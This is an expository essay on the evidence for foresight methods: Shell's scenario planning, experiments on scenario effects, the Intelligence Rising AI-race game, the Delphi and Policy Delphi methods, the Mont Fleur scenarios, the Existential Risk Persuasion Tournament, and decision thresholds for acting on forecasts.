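The B family of scenarios described the future that most of Shell's managers expected, in which oil stayed plentiful, and set out what it would require. One version needed about ten years of weak economic growth, although a boom was already beginning. Another, the "three-miracles" scenario, needed the oil companies to find enough new oil in every region at once. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance, so the odds of success in four independent regions would be under 1 percent. The scenario also needed producing countries to drain their reserves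 to suit their customers, and a world without wars, accidents or sudden peaks in demand, because no spare capacity would remain. Wack thought that top managers paid attention mainly because the B scenarios undermined what many of them believed.

By 1973 Wack considered the disruption certain, and only its date, its size and people's reactions uncertain. He compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. He warned exploration and production managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refining and sales managers that their industry was about to become a low-growth one. That October, Arab producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

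Wack called a manager's picture of the world a "microcosm" and the real world the "macrocosm". Managers choose among the actions that make sense within their microcosm, and others credit them with good judgment when that picture matches the real world. During a sabbatical in Japan, he noticed that Nippon Steel and the French steelmaker Usinor behaved differently because they saw the steel market differently, though each acted rationally on its own view. Wack stopped trying to produce a good document about the future and set out to change "the image of reality in the heads of critical decision makers". Planners could discredit an outdated picture, but managers had to build the new one themselves from the parts of the scenarios that were relevant to their own work.

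This made the design of the scenarios as important as the analysis. In his second article, Wack recalls telling a well-known futurist that the futurist's six scenarios were beautifully written but "impenetrable". Wack's own 1972 set also had six, which he later considered far too many.

### How much the scenarios changed at Shell

Wack supplied some of the best evidence against a heroic version of this story. After presenting the 1972 scenarios to Shell's second tier of managers, he thought he had won over a large share of them. Over the following months he found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. His team had also warned the governments of the main oil-importing countries, and he concluded from those talks that they would react only after the fact.

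The 1973 scenarios had little time to do better before the embargo. Wack writes that the events of October soon convinced any managers who still had doubts, so nobody can tell how many the scenarios would have convinced on their own.

He does credit the scenarios with some decisions. Shell gave its national companies more freedom because the shock would affect each country differently, and it prepared for a deeper recession than it might otherwise have expected. According to the introduction to his article, Shell also sold its surplus oil in 1981 before prices collapsed, while other oil companies were stockpiling reserves after the outbreak of the Iran–Iraq war. But most of this account comes from the head of the team that wrote the scenarios, and no one knows what Shell would have done without them. Shell's planners had foreseen the sellers' market before they adopted scenarios, so the method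 probably did more to persuade managers that it was coming than to predict it. According to an article in strategy+business, managers at Shell and at most other companies that write scenarios have long struggled to base effective decisions on them.

Shell's reputation helped scenario planning spread anyway. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, cite a survey in which 38 percent of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it by 1981. They also cite a study that linked it to faster growth and higher profits, but point out that stronger companies may be more likely to try it.

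A case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, which Chermack and colleagues summarise, is similarly hard to interpret. In 2005 the center's director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the center became an "integrator" that linked NASA with private companies and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. Yet the integrator idea gained support in the following years, and the center formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist. The scenarios may have introduced the idea, but private spaceflight was also growing at the time, and the leaders might have changed their minds without the scenarios.

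### What the experiments measured

Experimenters can compare people who have used scenarios with people who have not, or the same people before and after using them. The most useful experiments record what people forecast, choose or do. Others ask participants whether their thinking has improved, which they may not be able to judge.

When people are asked for a range that they are 90 percent sure will contain a figure, such as next year's market share, most give one that is too narrow. In 1993 the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students for such ranges on figures related to a strategic issue of their choice, such as profit margin, and found that they gave wider ones after using scenarios. He suggested that scenario planners use one bias to counter another. Added detail makes a story seem more likely, so several contrasting stories can make people take seriously outcomes that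 they would otherwise have ruled out. The same bias can also do harm. Tetlock found in experiments that scenarios can inflate the probabilities people assign to outcomes.

Schoemaker measured thinking directly, but a wider range is an improvement only if the first one was too narrow. He also had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek, who had one, found the opposite in 1996. According to Phadnis and colleagues, psychology undergraduates who had read scenarios became more confident in their 50-year forecasts of matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Phadnis and colleagues suggest the results may differ because of the control group or because Schoemaker's students knew their topics better.

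Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias. Someone with this bias might approve a project with a 70 percent chance of success but reject the same project when told it has a 30 percent chance of failure. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The first result is about thinking, since an experimenter can see whether the wording changed the answer. The second is weaker evidence because, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students reported the quality of their own decisions.

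Phadnis and colleagues ran one-day workshops for American transport agencies that wanted advice on what to build for the next 30 years. The experts who took part included company heads, freight executives and government planners. Each expert gave an opinion on every proposed investment, read one of three or four scenarios, and discussed it with others who had read the same one. The groups then met to compare all the scenarios. The experts filled in the same questionnaire before the exercise, after their own scenario and after the final discussion.

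| Host of the workshop | What the experts judged | Pairs of judgments, before and after | Change after seeing all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state transport department | 16 investments | 343 | 55% of judgments changed; confidence stayed about the same overall |
| An ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | 69% of judgments changed; average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
| A federal transport agency | Strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure | 351 | Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

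At the first two workshops, the experts often changed their advice without becoming more or less confident overall. They tended to move toward the scenario they had read. At the port, when an investment suited the expert's scenario, 63 percent of changed judgments became more favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgments. When the investment was wasteful in her scenario, 69 percent became less favourable, compared with 53 percent overall. Experts who had been certain at the start changed their judgments about half as often as the rest.

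These were experts' judgments about real projects, which makes them more relevant than students' answers to invented problems. But the agencies wanted everyone's advice, so the researchers had no control group. Some people change their answers when asked the same question again, and nobody knows how many of the changes happened for this reason. The experts in each group also voted on which investments suited their scenario, so some of the agreement between votes and opinions was to be expected. At the federal agency, the questionnaire indicated which strategies were more flexible, and this may have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for.

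Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, recorded how people behaved when running a simulated business over several rounds, in which they had to change their strategy to succeed. Players who worked through several scenarios adapted better. Healey and Hodgkinson found that the scenarios helped by strengthening players' belief in a new strategy, and that the effect depended on how well players had been doing before. This study comes closest to showing a change for the better, because the game's designers knew that switching was right. Managers in real companies do not know this in advance, and some of them ought to keep their old strategy.

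Thomas Chermack, a scenario researcher at Colorado State University, and several colleagues have surveyed participants before and after their organisations' own scenario projects, asking about matters such as how they make decisions. Summing up such research, Chermack and colleagues write that participants come to see more things as important, pay more attention to how the parts of a system affect one another, and trust each other more. These are self-reports, and someone who has spent two days in a workshop on thinking broadly knows what the organisers would like to hear. She may also sincerely believe that she now thinks more broadly without noticing anything she would have missed before. Surveys are better evidence of trust, since people usually know whether they trust a colleague.

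In their review, Balarezo and Nielsen judged the evidence for the benefits of scenario planning insufficient, partly because so much of it comes from practitioners describing their own work. There were too few large studies for them to combine the results statistically. Little has changed since, and in *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) still call the evidence mixed on whether scenario planning counters biases.

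### Intelligence Rising

Tabletop exercises work mainly by having people live through a story. In Intelligence Rising, players act out a race to build advanced AI. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed the game from a free-form role-play they first ran in 2017. They mainly wanted to teach, whereas RAND used its AGI games to collect policy recommendations. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) write in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* that the game is meant to explore plausible futures and make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

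Players form four teams representing two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team may take any two actions, such as proposing a treaty, poaching researchers or blockading a port, and it decides how to divide up its AI research. Teams choose without knowing what the others are doing, and may keep a choice secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, taking into account each team's budget and its scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power.

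Research advances along two tracks, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. New abilities lead to products, and products cause "concerns", such as disinformation, that the teams can try to reduce. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Dice help decide whether the system is safe. A score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everybody loses.

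Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. A game usually had 8 to 12 players. Players came from think tanks, university courses, AI companies, insurers and student groups, and in at least 25 games most of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Three facilitators each listed recurring storylines, then sorted their lists together in a session led by a colleague who had not run any of the games.

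| Pattern | What tended to happen | Rule or feature of the game behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of research | Governments and companies hacked rivals; a late theft could overturn the race | Teams have cyber power and can act in secret |
| Neglect of safety | Companies spoke up for safety but put off the research until the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it | Companies choose how to divide their research effort |
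| Attacks by the runner-up | The bloc in second place struck to stop the leader from finishing | Only some teams may meet their conditions for winning |
| National blocs | The Chinese government and company acted almost as one; American companies cooperated in return for favours | Each government plays alongside a company from its own country |
| Late policy | Governments reacted to harms after they appeared; stability fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | Each advance in AI brings new concerns |
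| Broken agreements | Few games had a deal to slow down or build AI jointly, and usually at least one party cheated | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply |
| Political swings | A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements | The United States holds an election every second turn |
| Conflict over chips | Disruption to Taiwan's chip exports slowed AI progress without stopping it | Teams need computing power for research |

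No team postponed using radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Yet many players worried about AI safety in real life, and at least one team championed it in almost every game. Games tended to end better when states cooperated effectively or when the teams paused before AGI to check that it would be safe.

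The designers had built some of these patterns into the game. They set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative, and in most games companies did race ahead. The players' refusal to delay is more informative, because they could choose freely. But they were trying to win a game, and mistakes had no real consequences for them.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The three facilitators helped to design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the article. Their impressions are not independent because they regularly compared notes. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. They recruited players by word of mouth, and most were young, well-educated and affluent people in Europe and North America. These players were more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones, and the facilitators could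 not tell whether the more confident portrayals were more accurate. Even American players struggled to switch between a Democratic and a Republican president. The game also gives small companies no role beyond an occasional surprise, although start-ups were producing many of the leading AI systems by the time the article appeared.

The facilitators believe the game led players to accept that AI could transform the world, to see how rivals with other goals can defeat a good plan, and to give more weight to cybersecurity and computing power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues present these as impressions from talking to players during and just after the games, and planned a separate study using surveys and interviews. So far the evidence is weaker than that from Chermack's surveys, in which participants at least answered questions both before and after.

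The facilitators describe in more detail how years of running the game changed their own minds. They worried more that a race for AI could lead to war. They also grew more willing to accept that China might win the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They were more willing because they judged that losing the race but keeping one's autonomy is far better than a global catastrophe, and because the teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible in games that China won.

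### Whether the new view is better

The facilitators' second reason illustrates the main objection to this kind of exercise, that people may leave with a worse picture of the world. Most of the people playing the Chinese government were Westerners, so the games taught the facilitators how Westerners imagine China would behave. The real Chinese government may or may not be as careful.

The pace of the game raises the same problem. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would conclude that real progress might exceed their own expectations. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to the designers' estimates, so players who accepted the lesson ended up better informed. But the game would have been just as persuasive if real progress had slowed down.

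*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at an event at Harvard University. Their average estimate of the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the share who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17 to 28 percent. The event was not a futures exercise, but its survey has the same limit as a workshop questionnaire, because the answers don't show whether people moved closer to the truth.

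An exercise can also strengthen the view it was meant to change. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) re-examines a failed exercise with nine senior managers at a company it calls Beta Co. The managers knew that their strategy was failing but saw serious risks in every alternative. In interviews before the exercise, they passed responsibility to the board, insisted that they had 10 or 20 years to adapt, and played up the company's strengths. Wright and colleagues argue that people in this position avoid the problem even more if they see bleak scenarios and no attractive way out. They recommend interviewing managers first to find out whether an exercise is likely to help.

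Scenario planners reply that they do not ask anyone to believe a scenario. They argue that scenarios should be compared with the single, unexamined expectation that managers would otherwise rely on, which can be badly wrong. Wack gives the example of a major oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand. Actual demand in 1984 fell far outside the forecast range. A set of contrasting stories also protects people from becoming too attached to one.

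Phadnis and colleagues' workshops give this reply some support. Experts who had read one scenario leaned towards it, but seeing the whole set did not make them more confident overall, and at the federal agency it made them more willing to choose plans they could adjust later. Such plans are useful in many futures, including ones that no scenario described, but an agency that holds money back for later cannot spend it on roads now.

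The reply works less well when an exercise pushes everyone in the same direction, as Wack's did in 1973. He had stopped treating plentiful oil as a possibility and kept only two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too early. These were a sensible check on timing but still assumed that the disruption would come. Believing Wack helped Shell's managers because he was right about oil, and an equally persuasive planner who was wrong would have harmed the company.

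Researchers could test whether an exercise improves participants' views by asking participants and a control group to forecast events over the following year or two, then comparing their Brier scores. If the exercise had opened people's minds in a useful way, participants should also be surprised less often by events they had considered almost impossible.

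## Aiming at agreement within a group

A good exercise may help everyone in a group think more clearly but leave the group unable to act, because its members have reached different conclusions. Some exercises therefore aim at agreement. The best-known technique is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at RAND in the early 1950s. Organisations have since used it to plan weapons, public transport and school curricula.

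### How a Delphi study works

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, blames the poor judgment of many meetings on three things. The person who talks most has the most influence, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation concerns people's own interests. Members also feel pressure to conform.

The participants in a Delphi study don't meet. They answer the same questionnaire separately and anonymously, and the organiser then tells everyone the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes inviting people whose answers fall outside this range to defend or reconsider them. The organiser may pass on their reasons without naming them, and everyone then answers again. There are usually three or four rounds, and the median of the last one becomes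 the group's answer, though some disagreement normally remains.

Suppose five engineers estimate how many months a tunnel will take to build, and it will take 60. After each round, every engineer moves their estimate halfway towards the median.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 20 | 25 | 27.5 |
| Farid | 24 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Hugo | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ines | 40 | 35 | 32.5 |
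| Jonas | 60 | 45 | 37.5 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Average error | 25.2 | 27.6 | 28.8 |

By the third round the engineers seem close to agreement, but their answer is still half the true figure. Their average error has grown, mainly because Jonas, who was right, moved most of the way towards the others. The median hasn't moved, and Dalkey points out that it can't if people only move towards it without crossing it.

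According to Dalkey, a group can improve because people who know more tend to keep their estimates. Suppose two engineers who have built such a tunnel before estimate 50 months and won't change their answer, while three others guess 20. The average is 32. If the three then move to 32, the average rises to 39.2, which is closer to the truth if the engineers are about right. But if the engineers were badly wrong and the other three nearly right, the same process would make the group's answer worse. Delphi therefore works best when the people who keep their estimates are the ones who know most.

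### Whether convergence improves accuracy

Dalkey and Helmer (1963) state in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that the aim was to obtain the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. In their experiment, which RAND ran in 1951, seven people (four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer) were asked to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, RAND kept the report secret for about ten years.

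Mukherjee (2017), in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you*, reports that the experts' first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. After five rounds they ranged from 167 to 360, so the highest answer had gone from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest. The median rose from 200 to 276, which means that the experts did more than move towards the middle. The experiment showed that the procedure could bring experts closer to agreement, although Mukherjee notes that they may have talked to one another between the weekly rounds. Nobody could check the answer, so the experiment did not show whether the estimates became more accurate.

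In 1968 Dalkey tested whether feedback made a group more accurate by asking students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, questions with known answers, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. After feedback, the group's median was more accurate on 89 of 220 questions, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80. The improvement was small, and the students' answers converged much more than they improved. How far students moved depended mainly on their distance from the median and only slightly on their distance from the truth. Passing on people's reasons did not help.

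In Dalkey's first round, when students answered independently, the groups that agreed more closely tended to be more accurate. After feedback the answers were closer together, but the error was larger than their closeness would have suggested. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". Agreement among experts is therefore better evidence when they reach it before hearing one another's answers.

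Harold Sackman, also at RAND, went further. His *Delphi Assessment* (1974) called the agreement that Delphi produces "specious" and recommended that institutions stop using the method until someone had validated it. Sackman compared this agreement with the results of a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to drift. People who watched it alone gave different estimates of how far it moved, but they soon settled on a shared figure when they heard one another's estimates. Sackman thought the median had the same influence on Delphi participants, who took it for the correct answer. He also thought that by the third or fourth round even the most stubborn participants may give in to spare everyone another questionnaire. He defined authentic consensus as agreement that people reach by learning from one another and arguing the issue out.

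Sackman's comparison explains how a group can agree on something that isn't real, but Dalkey's questions had true answers, and his groups' answers improved more often than they got worse. Later experiments also support Delphi. In their 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups beat a simple statistical combination of individual answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won five, lost one and tied two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of running a group. They also warned that the laboratory version differs in important ways from the original method, so a good result from students answering almanac questions may not carry over to experts working on a 30-year problem.

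Dalkey reported from experience that groups accept a Delphi result more readily than a consensus they reach in a meeting, partly because every member's opinion counts towards it and nobody has to take the blame. Accuracy scores do not measure this acceptance. It helps a body that has to carry out a decision together, but it also makes a wrong answer harder to correct.

### Delphi as a search for disagreement

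Murray Turoff, a physicist who worked on emergency planning in the White House, introduced the *Policy Delphi* in 1969 and described it in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's (1975) *The Delphi Method*. A Policy Delphi tries to bring out "the strongest possible opposing views" on a question rather than agreement. Turoff argued that policy issues have no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". An engineer can estimate what a dam will cost, but that estimate does not settle whether a government should flood a valley. Turoff thought a decision-maker wants to see all the options and the evidence for each, and does not want a group to make the decision.

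The participants, usually 10 to 50 people chosen because their interests differ, start with a list of issues and options, to which they can add. They rate how desirable and how feasible each option is. The organisers then look for options with split ratings and ask people for the assumptions behind their positions. Everyone rates how important each assumption is and how confident they are that it is true. Finally, people rate the options again. The scales have no neutral answer because Turoff wanted to make people think each question through, but anyone may answer "no judgment".

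The extra ratings are meant to show what kind of disagreement the group has. Suppose a region is considering whether to close a coal-fired power station, and two members rate closure as undesirable. One thinks the electricity supply will fail, and the other accepts that it will hold but puts the workers' jobs first. A study of the grid could change the first member's mind, while the second might want a retraining fund. An ordinary Delphi study would record the same answer for both.

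Turoff meant the Policy Delphi to identify disagreements before a committee met to discuss them. Its weakness is its dependence on the organisers, who write the first list of options, summarise the arguments and may add comments when they think people are neglecting an issue. Turoff relied on their integrity. Ordinary Delphi studies have the same weakness. Linstone and Turoff describe a common failure in which the organisers ignore a disagreement, the discouraged dissenters drop out, and the remaining members produce an "artificial consensus".

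### Mont Fleur

A scenario exercise can also bring opponents together without asking them to agree on a forecast or a policy. The most famous attempt took place in South Africa, after Nelson Mandela's release in 1990 and before the first election open to all races in 1994. Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, invited 22 people to workshops in 1991 and 1992 at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Stellenbosch. They included politicians from the African National Congress (ANC) and the more radical Pan Africanist Congress, trade unionists, academics and white business executives. Adam Kahane, from Shell's scenario team, ran the sessions.

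Kahane allowed participants to ask why something happened in a story and what happened next, but not to object that they disliked the story or that it could not happen. This let a mining executive and a socialist work on the same story without either conceding anything. The participants narrowed about 30 stories to four, each of which depends on how the country answers a question about the transition.

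| Scenario | The turning point | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | The white government avoids a settlement with the majority | Conflict and isolation continue, and the sides have to negotiate later in worse conditions |
| Lame Duck | A settlement is reached, but the transition is long and the government weak | The government tries to please everyone, investors wait, and the economy stagnates |
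| Icarus | A strong elected government spends far beyond its means | A short boom ends in inflation, a currency crisis and collapse, which hurt the poor most |
| Flight of the Flamingos | The new government has power and keeps its policies affordable | Growth starts slowly and lasts, and more people share in it |

The group published the stories in 1992 as a newspaper supplement, made a video and presented them to more than 50 organisations, including political parties. The Icarus story mattered most, because it was a warning to the left that people from the left had helped to write. Two participants later ran the country's economic policy: Trevor Manuel, then the ANC's head of economic policy, became finance minister in 1996, and his colleague Tito Mboweni became governor of the central bank in 1999. In 1996 the government adopted a strategy that aimed to cut the budget deficit to 3 percent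 of national income. When Mboweni took up his post at the bank, he assured his audience that "We are not Icarus".

The claim that Mont Fleur changed policy rests mostly on such remarks and on interviews with people who took part. Manuel later said there was no straight line from the workshops to the government's policies, although he thought a fair amount could be traced back to them. Other causes favoured the same policies. The Soviet Union had collapsed, the International Monetary Fund had attached a promise of budget restraint to a loan in 1993, and investors were selling the rand in 1996. Businesses were also promoting their own scenarios. The political economist Patrick Bond has argued that such exercises helped to draw the ANC's leaders into a bargain that suited big business. Bond and the organisers both think the exercises had influence, but they disagree about whether it was good.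 Nobody can observe what policy would have been without Mont Fleur. There is good evidence that the project gave rivals a shared vocabulary, since politicians were still using it years later, but only weak evidence that it determined a budget.

The participants had reached a kind of shared understanding, agreeing on what would follow from each choice although their parties still wanted different things. They may also have agreed on something mistaken. Unemployment remained very high under the cautious policies, so avoiding the Icarus scenario did not bring about the Flamingos scenario. A group that had thought harder about the gap between the two might have written a fifth scenario.

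### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument could bring people who disagree about the gravest risks, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, closer to agreement. The exercise ran from June to October with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team could read another team's arguments before its members gave their final answers. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and also rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants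 with good arguments had a reason to share them.

Accurate forecasts for 2100 are difficult to reward because most of the participants will be dead by then. For the distant questions, the organisers asked people to state their own beliefs and to predict the median answers of the experts and of the superforecasters, and paid them for predicting those medians well. This gives people a reason to study what the other group thinks, but it does not test whether either group is right.

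Few of the tournament's participants changed their minds much, even among the most active. The median expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. In the Delphi experiments, by contrast, students moved towards a median after seeing only a few numbers. The students had no stake in questions such as the number of telephones in Africa, while the tournament's participants had professional reputations or forecasting records to defend and, in many cases, long-held views about how to reason from little evidence.

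By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

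| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was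 0.01 million. The experts may have expected all technology to advance faster, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

The AI results share a cause, so a reader could treat them as one piece of evidence. The experts gave the outcomes about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now put the odds at roughly 72 to 28 in favour of the experts' view of how fast AI improves. The short-run scores did not help with the separate question of how dangerous AI will be. More questions close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

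In the same check, individual participants forecast no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast, and it probably beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. This gain came from pooling their answers, without participants having to persuade one another.

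### Whether policy needs a common view

Many people who work in government think experts must agree before policy can move. A minister who gets an estimate of 3 percent from one adviser and 0.38 percent from another can pick whichever suits her, and so can her opponents. Industries have delayed regulation by exploiting visible disagreement among scientists. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "Doubt is our product". Countries negotiating a treaty also need some common ground, because each must explain to its own public why it is accepting a burden.

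Sarma and colleagues take the opposite view and put structured disagreement above consensus. They observe that defence planners argue about how likely a war over Taiwan is but do not wait to agree on a probability before they prepare for one. They also doubt that experts will resolve their differences about AGI before governments have to make important decisions, and some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years. An agency that waited for agreement before preparing could run out of time.

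The history of protecting the ozone layer partly supports each side. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, although scientists had not yet settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. The evidence became much firmer over the following months, and the resulting scientific consensus helped governments agree in 1990 to phase the chemicals out completely.

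A group needs to agree on what to do, but its members can have different reasons for doing it. Suppose, for simplicity, that a precaution would remove the risk of extinction from AI entirely. If taking it is a thousandth as bad as extinction, it is worth taking at any risk above 0.1 percent, so both the median expert and the median superforecaster in the tournament should support it. If it is a fiftieth as bad, the threshold is 2 percent, and only the expert should support it. If it is a tenth as bad, neither should. The disagreement about risk matters only for precautions between these extremes, and an organiser who knows which those are can stop trying to resolve it for the others.

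The case for aiming at consensus is stronger when members have to keep to the decision for years. A government that joined a treaty for reasons it never examined may leave when the news changes. Even then, a record of who supports the treaty and why is more useful than a single agreed probability, because it shows which news would end that support.

That record is hard to produce. The tournament's four months of debate did not sort the disagreement over AI neatly into facts, theories and values. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in a smaller study, published in 2024. It brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, and asked them to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would destroy humanity or its prospects by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics'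 was 0.12 percent. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow this 20-point gap by only about one point.

However, the study did identify part of what the groups disagreed about. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a large fall in population or well-being, the sceptics' median forecast was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Much of their dispute therefore concerned when AI would do serious damage and how bad it would be. Averaging their forecasts for 2100 would have given about 10 percent, a figure neither group believed, and would have hidden how much they agreed about the longer run.

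## Aiming to prompt a decision

A group can agree that a precaution is worth taking and still not take it, because no member has the money, authority or time. An exercise that aims at action has to reach someone who does.

### From the exercise to the action

Suppose a city rehearses a flood, and the players discover that the pumps in the main hospital's basement would fail within hours. Somebody responsible for the hospital has to hear about it and have options, such as moving the pumps upstairs or evacuating early. Early evacuation needs a trigger, perhaps a river level, so that staff know when to start. Moving the pumps requires a budget, and closing wards may require permission from the health authority. A year later, somebody has to check whether the pumps have been moved.

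Any of these steps can fail. If the organisers send their findings to "the city", each department may assume another will deal with them. If they recommend "greater resilience", the hospital's director has no specific proposal to accept or reject. If the trigger is "serious flooding", her staff may still be arguing about what counts as serious when the water comes in. She may decide to move the pumps after she has already spent this year's budget. And if nobody checks on progress, the work can remain unfinished for ten years.

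Managers interviewed for *Scenario-planning in strategic decision-making* described similar problems. Meyerowitz, Lew and Svensson asked 15 executives in South Africa what helps and hinders scenario planning. One, a department head in financial services, wanted scenarios to produce a list of things to do today and a list of things to do if a given scenario came about. Without these lists, he said, "you are almost wasting time". Another said that her company did not use scenarios often enough because it measured people on their current work. A third warned that too much analysis could stop a company from acting. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these obstacles are, but the answers are consistent with Wack's finding that most of Shell's critical decision centres did not act on his 1972 scenarios.

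### The decision threshold

Officials have made little use of forecasts, partly because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, no one can judge from a 20 percent chance of an event alone whether any action would help. Officials also need to know what a precaution costs and how much it would save.

Suppose that preparing costs *C* and averts a loss *L* if the event happens. An official who prepares pays *C* whatever happens. If she does not prepare, she loses *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so her average loss is *pL*. Preparing is cheaper on average when

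*C* < *pL*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*L*.

The ratio *C*/*L* is the decision threshold. The table applies it to two forecasters, one who puts the chance of an event at 20 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent, when preparing would avert a loss of 100.

| Cost of preparing | Threshold | Average loss without preparing, if the chance is 20% | Average loss without preparing, if the chance is 60% | What the forecasts imply |
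|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20 | 60 | Both: prepare |
| 40 | 40% | 20 | 60 | 20%: wait; 60%: prepare |
| 70 | 70% | 20 | 60 | Both: wait |

Settling the forecasters' dispute would not affect the official's choice if preparing costs 10 or 70, but it would determine her choice if preparing costs 40. Suppose preparing costs 40 and she thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right. Her own estimate is then 40 percent, which is the threshold, so she expects to lose 40 whether she prepares or waits. If she could find out who was right before choosing, she would either prepare, at a cost of 40, or wait, at an average loss of 20. Her expected loss would fall to 30, so she should pay up to 10 to find out. If preparing costs 10, she should pay nothing, because she would prepare whichever forecaster was right.

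Some precautions make the event less likely instead of softening its effects. A precaution that lowers the probability from *p* to *q* is worth taking when *p* − *q* is greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose the first forecaster thinks a new law would lower the risk from 20 to 15 percent, and the second thinks it would lower the risk from 60 to 55. Both expect the law to lower the risk by five percentage points, so neither should support it if *C*/*L* is 10 percent, even though they disagree widely about the danger. For this kind of choice, Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the outlook would change under a given investment or treaty.

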